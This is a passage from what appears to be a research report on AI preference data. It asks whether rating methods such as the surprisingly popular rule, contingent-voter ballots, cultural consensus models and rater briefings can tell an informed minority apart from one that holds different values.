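No published experiment appears to have been designed to test the SP rule on moral questions. The closest data come from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. In November 2009, it asked 3,226 people, most of them philosophers or graduate students, for their philosophical views, while 727 people predicted the results in a parallel survey. According to PhilPapers' analysis, they predicted the majority view but underestimated its support in 16 cases. One was the trolley problem, where the majority would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. On these questions, the SP rule would return the majority view.

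Respondents predicted that philosophers would call aesthetic value subjective rather than objective by 68% to 32%, but the actual split was 45% to 54%, so the rule would return "objective". *Majoritarian Philosophy*, another post on Overcoming Bias, treats professional philosophers' opinions as a reason to reconsider one's own. Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* says their later survey can serve as a guide "if philosophy has any tendency to converge to the truth". Whether the gap between the predicted and actual splits adds any evidence depends on the same condition, which the surveys can't test because nobody has an independent way to check the answers.

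Researchers have used BTS scores to judge how far to trust people's stated political preferences. Prelec describes a then unpublished study of US voters, with more than 4,500 people in its first wave. Participants gave the probability that they would vote for each party and predicted the result in their state. The fifth of participants with the lowest BTS scores were poor at predicting their own later behaviour. A high score was therefore a sign that someone would do what they said, and the researchers didn't use the scores to decide which party deserved to win.

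*Silence Routing* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) also tried to predict people's preferences, in this case for music. It reanalysed data from 56 people who had rated 24 excerpts from 0 to 100 for how much they liked them, how much people in general would like them and how hard their own liking was to judge. The study tested whether replacing some people's own ratings with their estimates of general liking would better predict another person's taste. It didn't run the SP rule. The replacement improved predictions over a wide range of settings, but only if people could stay silent on the excerpts they found hardest to judge. When everyone had to contribute on every excerpt, no setting gave a stable improvement. Estimates of other people's opinions can therefore be useful for questions of taste, but accuracy here meant predicting what one listener likes, and two listeners with opposite tastes could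 both be right.

The most direct test may need no new data. In the art study described earlier, Prelec and colleagues also asked participants to give each work a thumbs up or thumbs down and to estimate what percentage of the students and of the art professionals would give it a thumbs up. The paper doesn't use those responses. Researchers could apply the rule to the same people's tastes and price judgments about the same works, and see whether it overturns majorities less often on taste, where there is no correct answer.

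## Can raters show whether more information would change their minds?

Giving raters the missing facts and asking them again would distinguish the herbal remedy question from the biopsy question. An easier first step is to ask raters whether any fact would change their answer.

### A ballot that asks whose mind is made up

Grant Schoenebeck and Biaoshuai Tao built the voting mechanism in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* around whether more information would change a voter's mind. They distinguish contingent voters, whose preferred option depends on an unknown fact, from predetermined voters, who prefer the same option whatever the facts are.

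The running example is a university department deciding whether to hire a candidate who may be good or bad. Some members want to hire the candidate either way, perhaps because they work in the same field. Some want to reject the candidate either way, and the rest want to hire only a good one. Each member interviews the candidate separately and forms a good or bad impression, which is that member's signal. The mechanism is meant to find the option that more than half of the members would prefer if they knew whether the candidate was good.

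Each member picks one of four statements on a ballot. Those who pick either of the last two also predict what percentage of members will pick one of the two favourable statements.

| Statement | Vote counted as | Prediction entered |
|---|---|---|
| I definitely want to accept, whatever my colleagues say | favourable | 0% |
| I definitely want to reject, whatever my colleagues say | unfavourable | 100% |
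| The interview made me more inclined to accept than before | favourable | the member's own |
| The interview made me more inclined to reject than before | unfavourable | the member's own |

The department accepts if more than half of the members definitely want to accept, and rejects if more than half definitely want to reject. Otherwise, the organiser takes the median of all the predictions, and the department accepts if the favourable share is higher than that median. This is the same comparison as in the surprisingly popular (SP) rule, except that it uses the median instead of the average.

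With the last two statements, voters report a change of mind rather than a preference. Suppose an interview raises someone's estimate of the chance that the candidate is good from 10% to 30%. That person would still vote to reject, so an ordinary vote would lose the favourable evidence from the interview, but this ballot records it.

Suppose 20% of members always want to accept, 20% always want to reject and 60% are contingent. A good candidate makes a favourable impression on 40% of people and a bad one on 20%, and the two kinds of candidate are equally likely. These are the same percentages as in the herbal remedy example, so a contingent member with a favourable impression expects 33.3% of people to share it, and one with an unfavourable impression expects 28.6% to have a favourable one. To predict how many members will want to accept, each takes 60% of that figure and adds the 20% who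 always do. The first predicts 20% + 0.6 × 33.3%, or 40%, and the second predicts 20% + 0.6 × 28.6%, or about 37%.

| | Good candidate | Bad candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable share | 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 44% | 20% + 0.6 × 20% = 32% |
| Median prediction | 37% | 37% |
| Result of the mechanism | accept | reject |
| Result of a majority vote | reject | reject |
| What informed members would want | 80% accept | 80% reject |

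A majority vote rejects the good candidate, even though 80% of the members would want to hire that person if they knew the truth. The mechanism produces the right decision in both cases.

The mechanism enters 0% for everyone who definitely wants to accept because a lower median makes acceptance easier, so that is the prediction such a member would choose to rig the result. It also enters the prediction that members who definitely want to reject would choose, so neither group has a reason to lie. If the organiser collects everyone's own predictions instead, using the median limits the damage from false ones. Suppose the candidate is good and the 20% who always want to reject all predict 100%. The average prediction rises from about 38% to 51%, which is more than the favourable share of 44%, so a rule based on the average would reject. The median rises only to 40%, so the department still accepts.

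Schoenebeck and Tao prove that in a large group of honest voters the mechanism almost always finds what the informed majority would want. They also prove that no set of voters can gain more than a tiny amount by agreeing to lie. Because the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the group grows, they consider the mechanism usable in small groups. How small the group can be depends on the signals. With 105 voters divided as in the example, the mechanism would be wrong about 4% of the time. With one voter who always accepts, one who always rejects and three who are contingent, it would be wrong 35% of the time, hardly better than a majority vote, which would be wrong 38% of the time. The preference datasets described at the start of the report have panels of about five.

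### From hiring to rating

The ballot fits the "too risky" question quite well. Suppose the four raters who judged the answer about coming off a prescribed medicine all know that the chance of harm is either 0.5% or 2%. Raters 1 and 2 would accept a chance of up to 1%, so they are contingent, even though they voted differently. Rater 3, who would accept at most 0.1%, always wants to reject the answer, and rater 4, who would accept 5%, always wants to allow it. Raters 1 and 3 cast the same vote but would tick different boxes on this ballot.

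These labels depend on which facts are still uncertain. If the chance of harm might also be 10%, rater 4 becomes contingent. Nearly everyone has some threshold, so a rater can be predetermined only for a given range of possibilities, which a developer using the ballot would have to state.

The groups may also react to the same information in opposite ways. The mechanism assumes that good news about the candidate never makes anyone less keen to hire. But suppose raters learn that one of two short stories written by an AI system has an unhappy ending. Some will like it more for that and others less. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) studies voters of this kind and finds that, under mild assumptions, no mechanism has a stable pattern of voting that produces what an informed majority would want unless the larger group exceeds a certain share of the voters.

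### When nobody knows how many minds are made up

The contingent members in the example could make good predictions because they knew that 20% of their colleagues would accept anyone and 20% would accept no one. Schoenebeck and Tao assume that everybody knows these shares. They prove that without this assumption, no mechanism that ignores who submitted which ballot can both reliably find the informed majority's choice and leave voters with no incentive to lie.

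The proof uses two possible departments. In one, every member is contingent. In the other, a third of the members always want to accept the candidate and the rest are contingent. Nobody knows which department they are in. A bad candidate impresses no one, and a good candidate impresses one member in six.

Now suppose the candidate is bad and a third of the members want to accept regardless. These members all pretend to be contingent, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to report a good impression. The organiser receives ballots that all seem to come from contingent members, about one in six of whom report a good impression. An honest, entirely contingent department would send in almost the same ballots about a good candidate. In a large department, a mechanism that accepts the good candidate 99% of the time must also accept the bad one at least 86% of the time, although two-thirds of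 the members would have wanted to reject.

If the shares were public, this trick would fail. The honest members would know that a third of their colleagues always accept, so they would all predict a favourable share of at least a third. The faked share of one-sixth would be well below the median.

A department can count how many of its members work in the candidate's field, but a company that hires raters online has no such count. The company and its raters would both need to know what share of the pool would reject an answer regardless of the facts, and that share is a large part of what the company was hoping to learn. It could ask raters about this in a first round and publish the result, but those who wanted to influence the outcome could lie in that round too.

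Perhaps few raters would lie. The theorem concerns voters who care about the result, and a hired rater may not care much what a chatbot tells a stranger about honey. The proof also requires a third of the voters to change their ballots together. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) uses a weaker requirement, that no group up to a certain size can gain, and this may be enough for raters who never meet. Lying seems a more realistic worry when the answers concern abortion or immigration.

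Honest raters can also spoil the result by guessing the shares wrong. In the hiring example, suppose the contingent members think 14% of their colleagues would accept anyone, when the true figure is 20%. The median prediction then drops to 31%. A bad candidate still gets 32%, so the department hires that person.

Even when the mechanism works as intended, it returns a single winner chosen by a majority. Schoenebeck and Tao acknowledge that the majority can still impose its will on the minority, as in ordinary voting. If 70% of raters definitely want the blunt biopsy answer, the mechanism returns "blunt" without using any of the predictions. A developer who wants to protect a value minority would learn more from the completed ballots than from the winner, because the ballots show how many raters on each side said their minds were made up.

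### Do people know which of their views depend on facts?

That count is only useful if raters tick the right box, and the wording makes this difficult. Raters can sincerely pick "definitely" either because they are certain of a fact or because their preference doesn't depend on it. For example, a parent who brought up three healthy children on honey may "definitely" prefer the reassuring answer. Other raters couldn't change this parent's mind, but a hospital report on infant botulism might.

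It might work better to ask raters whether the matter has a correct answer at all. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 71 Princeton undergraduates and five students at a theological seminary 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and tastes, and asked whether there could be a correct answer as to whether each was true.

| Subject of the statement | Said there can be a correct answer |
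|---|---|
| Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 97% |
| Humans evolved from earlier primates | 83% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong | 83% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 79% |
| Giving to charity anonymously is good | 51% |
| Abortion is permissible | 22% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 17% |
| Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 17% |

People mostly classify clear facts as facts and clear matters of taste as opinions. They can also hold a view strongly and still recognize it as an opinion. In an earlier experiment with 50 students, participants agreed with some statements of taste about as strongly as with statements of fact, yet overwhelmingly called them opinions. A rater who strongly prefers gentle answers would probably admit that this is a preference.

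Ethical statements are the difficult case. Only nine of the 76 participants gave the same reply about all eight of them. Goodwin and Darley then picked two ethical statements that each participant felt strongly about and told them that somebody else disagreed. In 70% of cases, the participant said that there was a correct answer and that the other person was surely mistaken. Someone who knows about botulism would say the same about a rater who calls honey safe. A rater with a firm moral objection to an answer may say it too, even though no further fact would change that rater's mind. A rater can therefore believe that a question has a correct answer without their judgment being contingent on more information.

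People also seem to regard an ethical statement as more objective when they think others agree with it, according to the philosopher James Beebe's summary of a later paper by Goodwin and Darley, *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*. If the same holds for raters, a majority will be inclined to treat its own values as facts and the minority's as opinions. The design of the study matters as well. *Folk moral objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) found high rates of objectivism after changing details such as how well an alien party in the scenario could understand the harmful action.

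### Answers that people don't believe

Values can also disguise themselves as factual beliefs. In January 2017, researchers showed Americans two photographs of crowds and asked which contained more people. Econlib, an economics website, reports that 15% of Donald Trump's voters chose the much emptier one, taken at his inauguration, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's. One explanation is that they were cheering for their side. (A reader of the article offers another, that some thought the photographs unrepresentative and didn't want to appear to concede the point.)

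If people answer factual questions to support their party rather than to say what they believe, a small reward for accuracy should make them stop. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested this by paying Americans for their answers to factual questions about politics. According to Econlib, small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" reduced the gap between Republicans and Democrats by about 80%. Much of the gap seems not to have reflected settled beliefs on either side.

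The payments don't show what people believed instead. Some may have known the right answer, while others may have had only a hunch that favoured their party and dropped it once "don't know" also earned money. The partisan gap also doesn't always shrink this much. Another reader of the Econlib article quotes a magazine's account of a study on subjects such as immigration and gun control, where roughly 60 to 70% of the partisan differences remained even when people were paid and had access to news sources. This report is third-hand, but it suggests that many partisans sincerely believe the false claims they repeat.

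A developer could use this method on factual questions with known answers, paying raters for accuracy and checking whether two groups' answers move closer together. The method can't directly test a rater's claim that "no fact would change my mind", because there is no answer key for how a person would respond to new facts. The only way to check that claim is to give the rater the relevant fact and see whether their judgment changes.

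### Giving raters the facts

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues come closest to running this test in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. Each participant answered before and after three rounds of argument with an AI system that could cite sources. In some sessions, two AI debaters argued opposite sides. In others, a single AI adviser argued one side, which was wrong about half the time.

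Participants with mainstream views changed their answer in 24% of debate sessions and 38% of sessions with a single adviser. For sceptics, the figures were 28% and 35%. Although participants changed their answers more often with the adviser, their accuracy slipped from 61% to 60%, while in the debates it rose from 63% to 70%.

| First answer | The adviser argued for | Sessions | Changed their answer |
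|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | the truth | 83 | 75% |
| right | the falsehood | 140 | 51% |
| wrong | the falsehood | 90 | 19% |
| right | the truth | 135 | 10% |

A true argument changed three-quarters of wrong answers, which is encouraging for identifying contingent raters by informing them. But a false argument also changed half of right answers overall, and 60% of those from participants with mainstream views.

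Most other recent experiments on assisted raters compare separate groups, so they measure accuracy with and without help, but not how many raters changed their minds. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked online workers to check sentences from AI answers. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident, unassisted workers were right 69.3% of the time. Workers who saw the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. This four-point gain could mean that the evidence changed four judgments in a hundred, all for the better, or that it changed many more, some for the worse.

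Raters from the same pool later got better at the task, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the evidence no longer helped them noticeably, and the full output, which included the AI system's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Whether evidence gives raters new information therefore depends on what they already know how to find.

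These experiments show how misleading a rater's decision to change or keep an answer can be. But all of the tasks had right answers. None of the experiments gave raters information about a question of tone or acceptable risk, so they don't show how often people keep a preference after learning the relevant facts.

### Persuasion, deference and disputed facts

Suppose a developer briefs the 100 raters on the honey question, and they respond as participants responded to the single adviser. If the briefing is correct, about 52 of the 70 who preferred the reassuring answer will switch and about 27 of the 30 who rejected it will not, leaving a large majority for the right answer. If the developer instead argues that honey is safe, about half of the informed minority will give up the correct answer. In both cases many raters change their minds after receiving "information", so a switch shows that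 a rater's answer was open to argument, but the argument may have been bad.

A rater's failure to change their mind is just as ambiguous. Rahman and colleagues found that only a third of participants who began a debate both wrong and highly confident ended up right. The other two-thirds kept a false belief about a factual matter, so a developer who assumed that every unmoved rater had different values would have misclassified all of them.

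It would help to ask raters to estimate the fact itself, as well as judge the answer, both before and after the briefing. In the "too risky" example, raters 2 and 4 both start out believing that the chance of harm is 0.5%. If both raise their estimate to 2% and only rater 2 changes the verdict, rater 4's verdict evidently rests on a higher tolerance for risk. If rater 4 still says 0.5% after reading the briefing, the test can't show whether believing the 2% figure would change rater 4's verdict.

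Some raters also switch without new information. When ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The developer therefore needs a comparison group that answers twice without a briefing, and should attribute to the facts only the switching beyond that group's rate.

Deference is harder to subtract. A rater whose employer repeats a question after supplying a fact sheet may reasonably guess that the employer wants a different answer. When an AI system provides the briefing, the rater's attitude to AI matters too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions, even on an objective task. Such raters' answers would look contingent on information for almost any subject, including ones on which they have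 firm preferences.

A briefing that quotes sources and leaves out the conclusion seems safer than one that gives an AI system's verdict. In Jain and colleagues' study, workers who saw the AI system's reasoning and verdict did much better than unassisted workers when the verdict was right, and significantly worse when it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone helped in the first case and did no harm in the second. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar contrast when people checked AI answers against documents. AI-written explanations increased their reliance on the answers, while passages retrieved from the documents reduced it, with some tendency to trust correct answers too little. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also reports that access to the underlying evidence strongly affected people's decisions. Having raters commit to an answer before reading the briefing may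 also help, since Jain and colleagues cite research in which committing first reduced excessive reliance on AI advice.

None of this settles what the briefing should include. Specialists may disagree about how often people come to harm when they stop taking a medicine without supervision, and a rater who distrusts the source of the 2% figure has a factual disagreement with the developer that the briefing can't resolve. Even if every sentence in it is true, a briefing that gives the rate of harm but omits how many people felt better without the medicine will push raters toward "too risky". Presenting both sides, as in the debates, reduces this problem, but somebody still has to decide which claims deserve to be included.

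Using the test to keep an informed minority from being outvoted is also somewhat circular. A developer who can write an accurate briefing on honey already knows about botulism, and could correct the label without asking the raters again. The test is more useful for questions such as whether something is "too risky", when the rate of harm is well established but the developer doesn't know how much raters would still disagree if they all knew it.

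## Can patterns across many ratings separate ignorance from different values?

A briefing requires a second round of ratings and an agreed set of facts. If each rater has judged many answers, the ratings a developer already holds may offer a clue with less work. A rater who lacks knowledge should make mistakes in many places, while one with unusual tastes should disagree with other raters in a consistent way. Statisticians, anthropologists and computer scientists have built methods that use such patterns.

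### Estimating each rater's error rate

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling patients' records when nobody knows the true entries. The procedure starts with a provisional answer for each entry, usually the majority's, and calculates how often each observer disagrees with it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to observers who disagree less often, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

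This works well against careless raters. Someone who answers two-option questions at random matches the provisional answers about half the time, and soon has almost no influence.

A minority with consistent preferences fares worse. Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of biopsy answers, each with one blunt and one gentle version in random order. Seven raters prefer blunt answers, three prefer gentle ones, and all of them pick the kind they prefer 85% of the time. The procedure marks the blunt version as correct in nearly every pair, and estimates that the seven are right 85% of the time and the three 15% of the time. Because it rates the three as usually wrong, it counts their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. Each vote they cast for gentle multiplies the odds in favour of blunt by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

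The opposite conclusion fits the ratings equally well. If gentle is correct in every pair, the three are right 85% of the time and the seven are right 15% of the time. The procedure reaches the first conclusion only because it starts from the majority's answers. If the question had been about honey and the three had known about botulism, the opposite conclusion would have been correct.

### Answer keys held in common

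Anthropologists have a similar problem when they study a culture whose "correct" answers they don't know. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed cultural consensus theory, a method that infers both the answers and each person's knowledge from how often people agree.

Each person has a competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to a question instead of guessing. On true–false questions, someone with a competence of 0.7 is right 85% of the time, because half of the guesses succeed. Two people, i and j, give the same answer with probability

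DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2.

Doubling the observed rate of agreement between two people and subtracting one removes the agreement due to guessing and leaves DᵢDⱼ, the product of their competences. For example, two people with a competence of 0.7 agree 74.5% of the time, and 2 × 0.745 − 1 = 0.49 = 0.7 × 0.7. With three or more people, there are enough pairs to work out everyone's competence. Bayes' rule then weights each person's vote by their competence. One person with a competence of 0.9 counts for as much as nearly 15 people with a competence of 0.1, so a few experts can outvote a much larger group of people who mostly guess.

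Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students and 40 general-knowledge statements. The competence scores, calculated without the answers, correlated at 0.93 with scores based on the real answers, and the method classified 39 statements correctly. Its one error was classifying as true the false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most students believed. Using only four of the students, two of them weak, the method classified 37 statements correctly.

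The method assumes that one answer key applies to everybody. To check this, researchers put the corrected agreement between every pair of people into a table and calculate its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each separate pattern accounts for. One shared key should produce one large eigenvalue and several small ones. McCoy reports that, by convention, the first should be at least three times the second. For the 41 students, they were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5.1.

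In data on illness from a Guatemalan town, the check passed for one question and failed for another. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. Romney and colleagues then analysed the 12 people with positive scores separately, in case they formed a culture of their own, but still found no single answer key. They concluded that these 12 had no coherent shared beliefs about the remedies. The check can therefore fail because there is a general lack of consensus, as well as because there are two organised camps.

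### Six raters and two camps

Suppose six raters each have a competence of 0.7, but four follow one answer key and two follow another. The result depends on how the keys are related. The figures below assume enough items that chance averages out, and the diagonal of the table contains each rater's squared competence.

| | Keys unrelated | Keys exactly opposite | Keys match on 80% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
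| Corrected agreement within a camp | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Corrected agreement between camps | 0 | −0.49 | 0.29 |
| First eigenvalue | 1.96 | 2.94 | 2.44 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Scores of the four raters | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| Scores of the two raters | 0 | −0.7 | 0.55 |

If the camps agree no more often than by chance, the first eigenvalue is only twice the second, so the test correctly finds two answer keys. A developer who skipped the test and relied on the scores would conclude that the two raters know nothing.

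If the camps are exact opposites, only one eigenvalue is above zero, and the problem shows up in the two negative scores but not in the ratio. Romney and colleagues don't allow negative competence and treat it as a sign that the model doesn't apply. They add that "preference" data need other kinds of models. Exact opposites are likely in AI feedback because raters who differ only over bluntness will make opposite choices on every pair that differs only in tone.

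The last column may be the most realistic, since people who disagree about tone usually agree that a clear answer is better than a garbled one. Its ratio is 4.8 to one, so the two camps pass as a single culture with two slightly less competent members. With camps of four and two, this happens whenever their keys match on more than about 70% of items.

The test also misses small camps. When the keys are unrelated and everyone is equally competent, the ratio of the eigenvalues equals the ratio of the camps' sizes. The test detects 30 dissenters in 100, where the ratio is 2.3 to one, but with 20 the ratio is four to one and the dissenters look like people who were guessing.

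The test also raises false alarms. McCoy calculated eight of these ratios for the seven studies Prelec and colleagues had used to test the surprisingly popular (SP) rule. Every question had one correct answer, yet four of the ratios fell between 2.6 and 2.9. Three of the four came from state capitals and general knowledge, where people who don't know the answer may share the same misleading clue.

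### Allowing for more than one key

Later versions of the theory allow more than one answer key. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) describes how Anders and Batchelder extended the true–false model in 2012 to groups with different keys, and does the same for answers on a continuous scale. Each person belongs to one group and follows its key. The correlation between two people's answers is the product of three numbers: how closely the first person follows their own key, how closely the second follows theirs, and how closely the two keys resemble each other. Researchers choose the number of keys by counting the large eigenvalues before the rest level off, then check whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data.

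With such a model, the two raters in the first column would get a competence of 0.7 on their own key. That is an improvement for a value minority. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, give perceptions of leadership as a subject on which groups can hold incompatible consensuses, each with its own "ground truth". But for the honey question, a second key would mean that honey is safe for infants according to one group and dangerous according to the other.

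Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, similarly object that single-key methods underrate people who hold a reasonable minority view. Their method groups similar answers to each task and gives workers a high reliability score if they tend to belong to large groups, even if those groups aren't the majority. If a crowd of 100 always split into the same camps of 70 and 30, members of the smaller camp would score less than half as high as members of the larger one, but far above someone whose answers nobody shared.

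Tian and Zhu gave 402 online workers nine tasks, such as finding the pictures that contained a building, counting objects and choosing the most beautiful images. One picture contained 65 small human-shaped drawings. Most workers tried to count them, but some answered zero, presumably because they didn't consider drawings to be humans. Zero was right on that reading of the question. The method always ranked these workers below those who answered 65, because their group was smaller. A rival method usually favoured 65 too, but, as in the biopsy example, some random starting points led it to treat the other group as reliable and return zero.

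### Why cultural consensus did well on state capitals

One result seems to show that patterns across questions can reveal when an informed minority is right. McCoy applied a newer version of cultural consensus theory to the same seven studies, and it did well even on state capitals, where majorities are often wrong. This version estimates how often each person says "true" when guessing. People who don't know a capital tend to accept the large city in the statement, so the method can discount many of their "true" votes and give more weight to "false".

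McCoy then reversed the coding of half the questions, so that "true" became "false". This changed only the labels, not the facts or what respondents knew, but on four of the seven studies the method's agreement with the truth fell to about chance level. The method had depended on uninformed respondents leaning toward the same label on every question. Comparisons of AI answers usually lack such a label, because "the first answer" has no fixed meaning across prompts.

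McCoy's own model combines people's record across questions with their vote predictions, and reversing the labels hardly affected it. When he removed the predictions, its results almost matched the majority's (a correlation of 0.995). He also barred the model from assigning negative expertise, because it might otherwise classify people who are consistently in the minority as consistently misinformed. With that restriction, it can rate them as consistently right, depending on their predictions. But like the SP rule, it assumes that every question has a correct answer.

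### Removing random error

Other methods use repeated ratings to find out which dissent is stable. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (*The Disagreement Deconvolution*, 2021) define a rater's primary label as the one they would give most often if asked about the same item many times. They use questions that a dataset asks more than once to estimate the chance that a rating differs from the rater's primary label. They then use that chance to estimate how raters would divide if everyone gave their primary label.

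The correction can be large. The ten people mentioned earlier who judged AI answers twice preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. This is the expected rate if each rating has a 20% chance of departing from the rater's primary label (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If all raters slip at that rate, a recorded split of 70 to 30 corresponds to stable opinions of about 83 to 17, and more than half of the minority votes would be slips by people who usually prefer the other answer.

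Gordon and colleagues used the corrected opinions to score software that flags toxic comments, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reported scores reached 0.95, but a system that matched every consensus label would score only 0.73 against individual raters' primary labels. The same correction barely changed the results for recognising objects in pictures. People evidently have stable disagreements about toxicity but few about which objects a picture contains.

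Stable disagreement occurs over facts as well as values, so this distinction doesn't separate the two. Gordon and colleagues mention a dataset, CREDBANK, whose raters judged whether reported events had really happened and were unanimous on only 2% of them. Some of that disagreement may have been carelessness, but a person who believes a false report will probably still believe it when asked again.

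Researchers who study labelled data have tried to make a different distinction, between errors and legitimate variation. Xu and colleagues cite the VariErr dataset paper (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024) for the importance of this distinction. They report that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in the two preference datasets described at the start are pure error, such as misread instructions. This is evidence against dismissing dissent as carelessness, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining disagreement comes from different values, because a careful and sincere rater may still have the facts wrong.

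### Why people agree

The calculations in this section use data on which answers go together, but the data don't show why raters agree. Suppose 100 raters answer 40 questions about herbal remedies. Thirty have trained as pharmacists and give the right answers, while the other 70 rely on the same magazine, which is wrong about all 40. In a second case, the 30 rely on the magazine and the 70 know the right answers. In a third, the raters instead compare 40 pairs of answers that differ only in tone, and 30 prefer gentle answers while 70 prefer blunt ones. All three cases can produce exactly the same table of ratings, so any method that uses only the table must treat them alike. Adding questions therefore doesn't remove the limit that applied to votes and predictions on a single question.

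*Uncovering the Latent Structures of Crowd Labeling*, by Tian and Zhu (a different Tian), attributes inconsistent labels to both the workers' knowledge and their personal preferences. Anders and colleagues propose their kind of model for eyewitness testimony and forecasts as well as for political polls and ideological beliefs. They say it is meant to find each group's "cultural truth", whereas forecasting models are meant to find the ground truth.

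Romney and colleagues identify a pattern that seems specific to knowledge. Tennis players should agree with one another about tennis more than non-players do, because people who don't know the answers give scattered ones. A small group that agrees closely within a scattered majority therefore looks like a group of experts, but 30 raters who care about tone, among 70 who don't and choose at random, would produce the same pattern. The pattern also disappears when uninformed people share a misconception, since they then agree as closely as experts do. The theory assumes that people answer independently once the correct answers are fixed. Readers of the same bad article violate that assumption, and the method treats their shared mistakes as evidence of competence.

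A developer can still learn something by reading the items on which two groups of raters disagree. If the groups agree about tone and length but disagree about infant feeding and drug doses, a difference in knowledge is a more plausible explanation than a difference in values. This works less well when the answers being compared are several paragraphs long and differ in both accuracy and style.

### Test items with known answers

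Many projects include items whose correct answers the organiser already knows, mostly to catch careless raters. The same items could help explain why a camp of raters disagrees with the rest. McCoy suggests something similar for forecasters who predict sales every quarter. Once the sales results are in, they show which forecasters have expertise, and the model can use this for the next forecast.

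In the honey example, a developer might add 20 questions about infant health. If the 30 raters who reject the reassuring answer get 90% of the questions right and the other 70 get 60%, the minority probably knows more. The developer could also compare how often the best and worst scorers reject the reassuring answer. If the best scorers reject it much more often, a difference in knowledge may explain the disagreement. If both groups reject it about equally often, a difference in values becomes more likely.

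Neither inference is safe. Knowledge and values can be correlated. Nurses, for example, may score higher than other raters and also prefer gentler answers, for reasons unrelated to their extra knowledge. Raters with equal scores can also differ in whether they know the one fact that matters. A parent may know a great deal about fevers and vaccines but never have heard that honey can carry botulism spores.

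Easy items mainly measure attention, because nearly everyone who reads them gets them right. To reveal an informed minority, the developer needs questions that most raters get wrong, and must therefore already know which popular beliefs are wrong. Twenty items are also too few to judge one person. A rater who would get 75% right in the long run will usually score between 12 and 18, although the average for a camp varies much less.

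The evidence on whether accuracy carries over to other items is mixed. In the forecasting studies by Rutchick and colleagues, the majority vote was more accurate among students with the top football quiz scores than among all students, but a perfect score on the politics quiz made almost no difference to the majority's election forecasts. Tian and Zhu found that workers who scored as reliable on five picture tasks, two of them about beauty, usually gave more consistent answers on four counting tasks. But workers can be consistent without being accurate, for example if they all overlook the same half-hidden apples. Romney and colleagues doubt that knowledge of one subject reliably predicts knowledge of another, since someone who knows a lot about sailing may know little about tennis. They also advise against putting much faith in the inferred answer to any particular question, because nobody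 can prove that the question belongs with the others.

Researchers could measure the carry-over in these studies because they eventually learned who won the games and how many apples there were. For a judgment that nobody can check, such as how a rare drug combination will affect patients in 20 years, a developer has to assume that skill on the test items still applies. For the biopsy question, there is no accuracy to carry over, so weighting raters' votes on tone by their medical test scores would only give more weight to the tastes of people who know more medicine.

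## Do real rating tasks divide into questions of fact and questions of value?

Most of the rating tasks that researchers have examined closely are neither purely factual, like the honey question, nor purely a matter of taste, like the biopsy question. A single rating often combines a prediction with a standard, and some disagreements come from something else, such as an ambiguous question or a rater who has no opinion.

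Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each of the two preference datasets described at the start and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes. These causes were among the most common.

| Cause of disagreement | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
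| Errors in an AI answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these look like matters of taste or interpretation. The last row is harder to place. Zhang and colleagues explain that raters may fail to notice an error, or may notice it and disagree about how much it matters. Both cases get the same code, even though a rater who misses a wrong date lacks information, while one who sees it and doesn't mind may have different priorities. The coding was also uncertain. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

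### Words that join a prediction to a standard

Raters often have to say whether an answer is "harmful", "helpful" or "toxic". Like "too risky" in the earlier example, each of these words combines a prediction with a standard. A rater who calls an answer helpful predicts that it will advance the user's aims and thinks the way it does so is worth rewarding. A rater who calls a comment toxic predicts that it will upset readers or drive them away, and thinks they should not have to put up with it.

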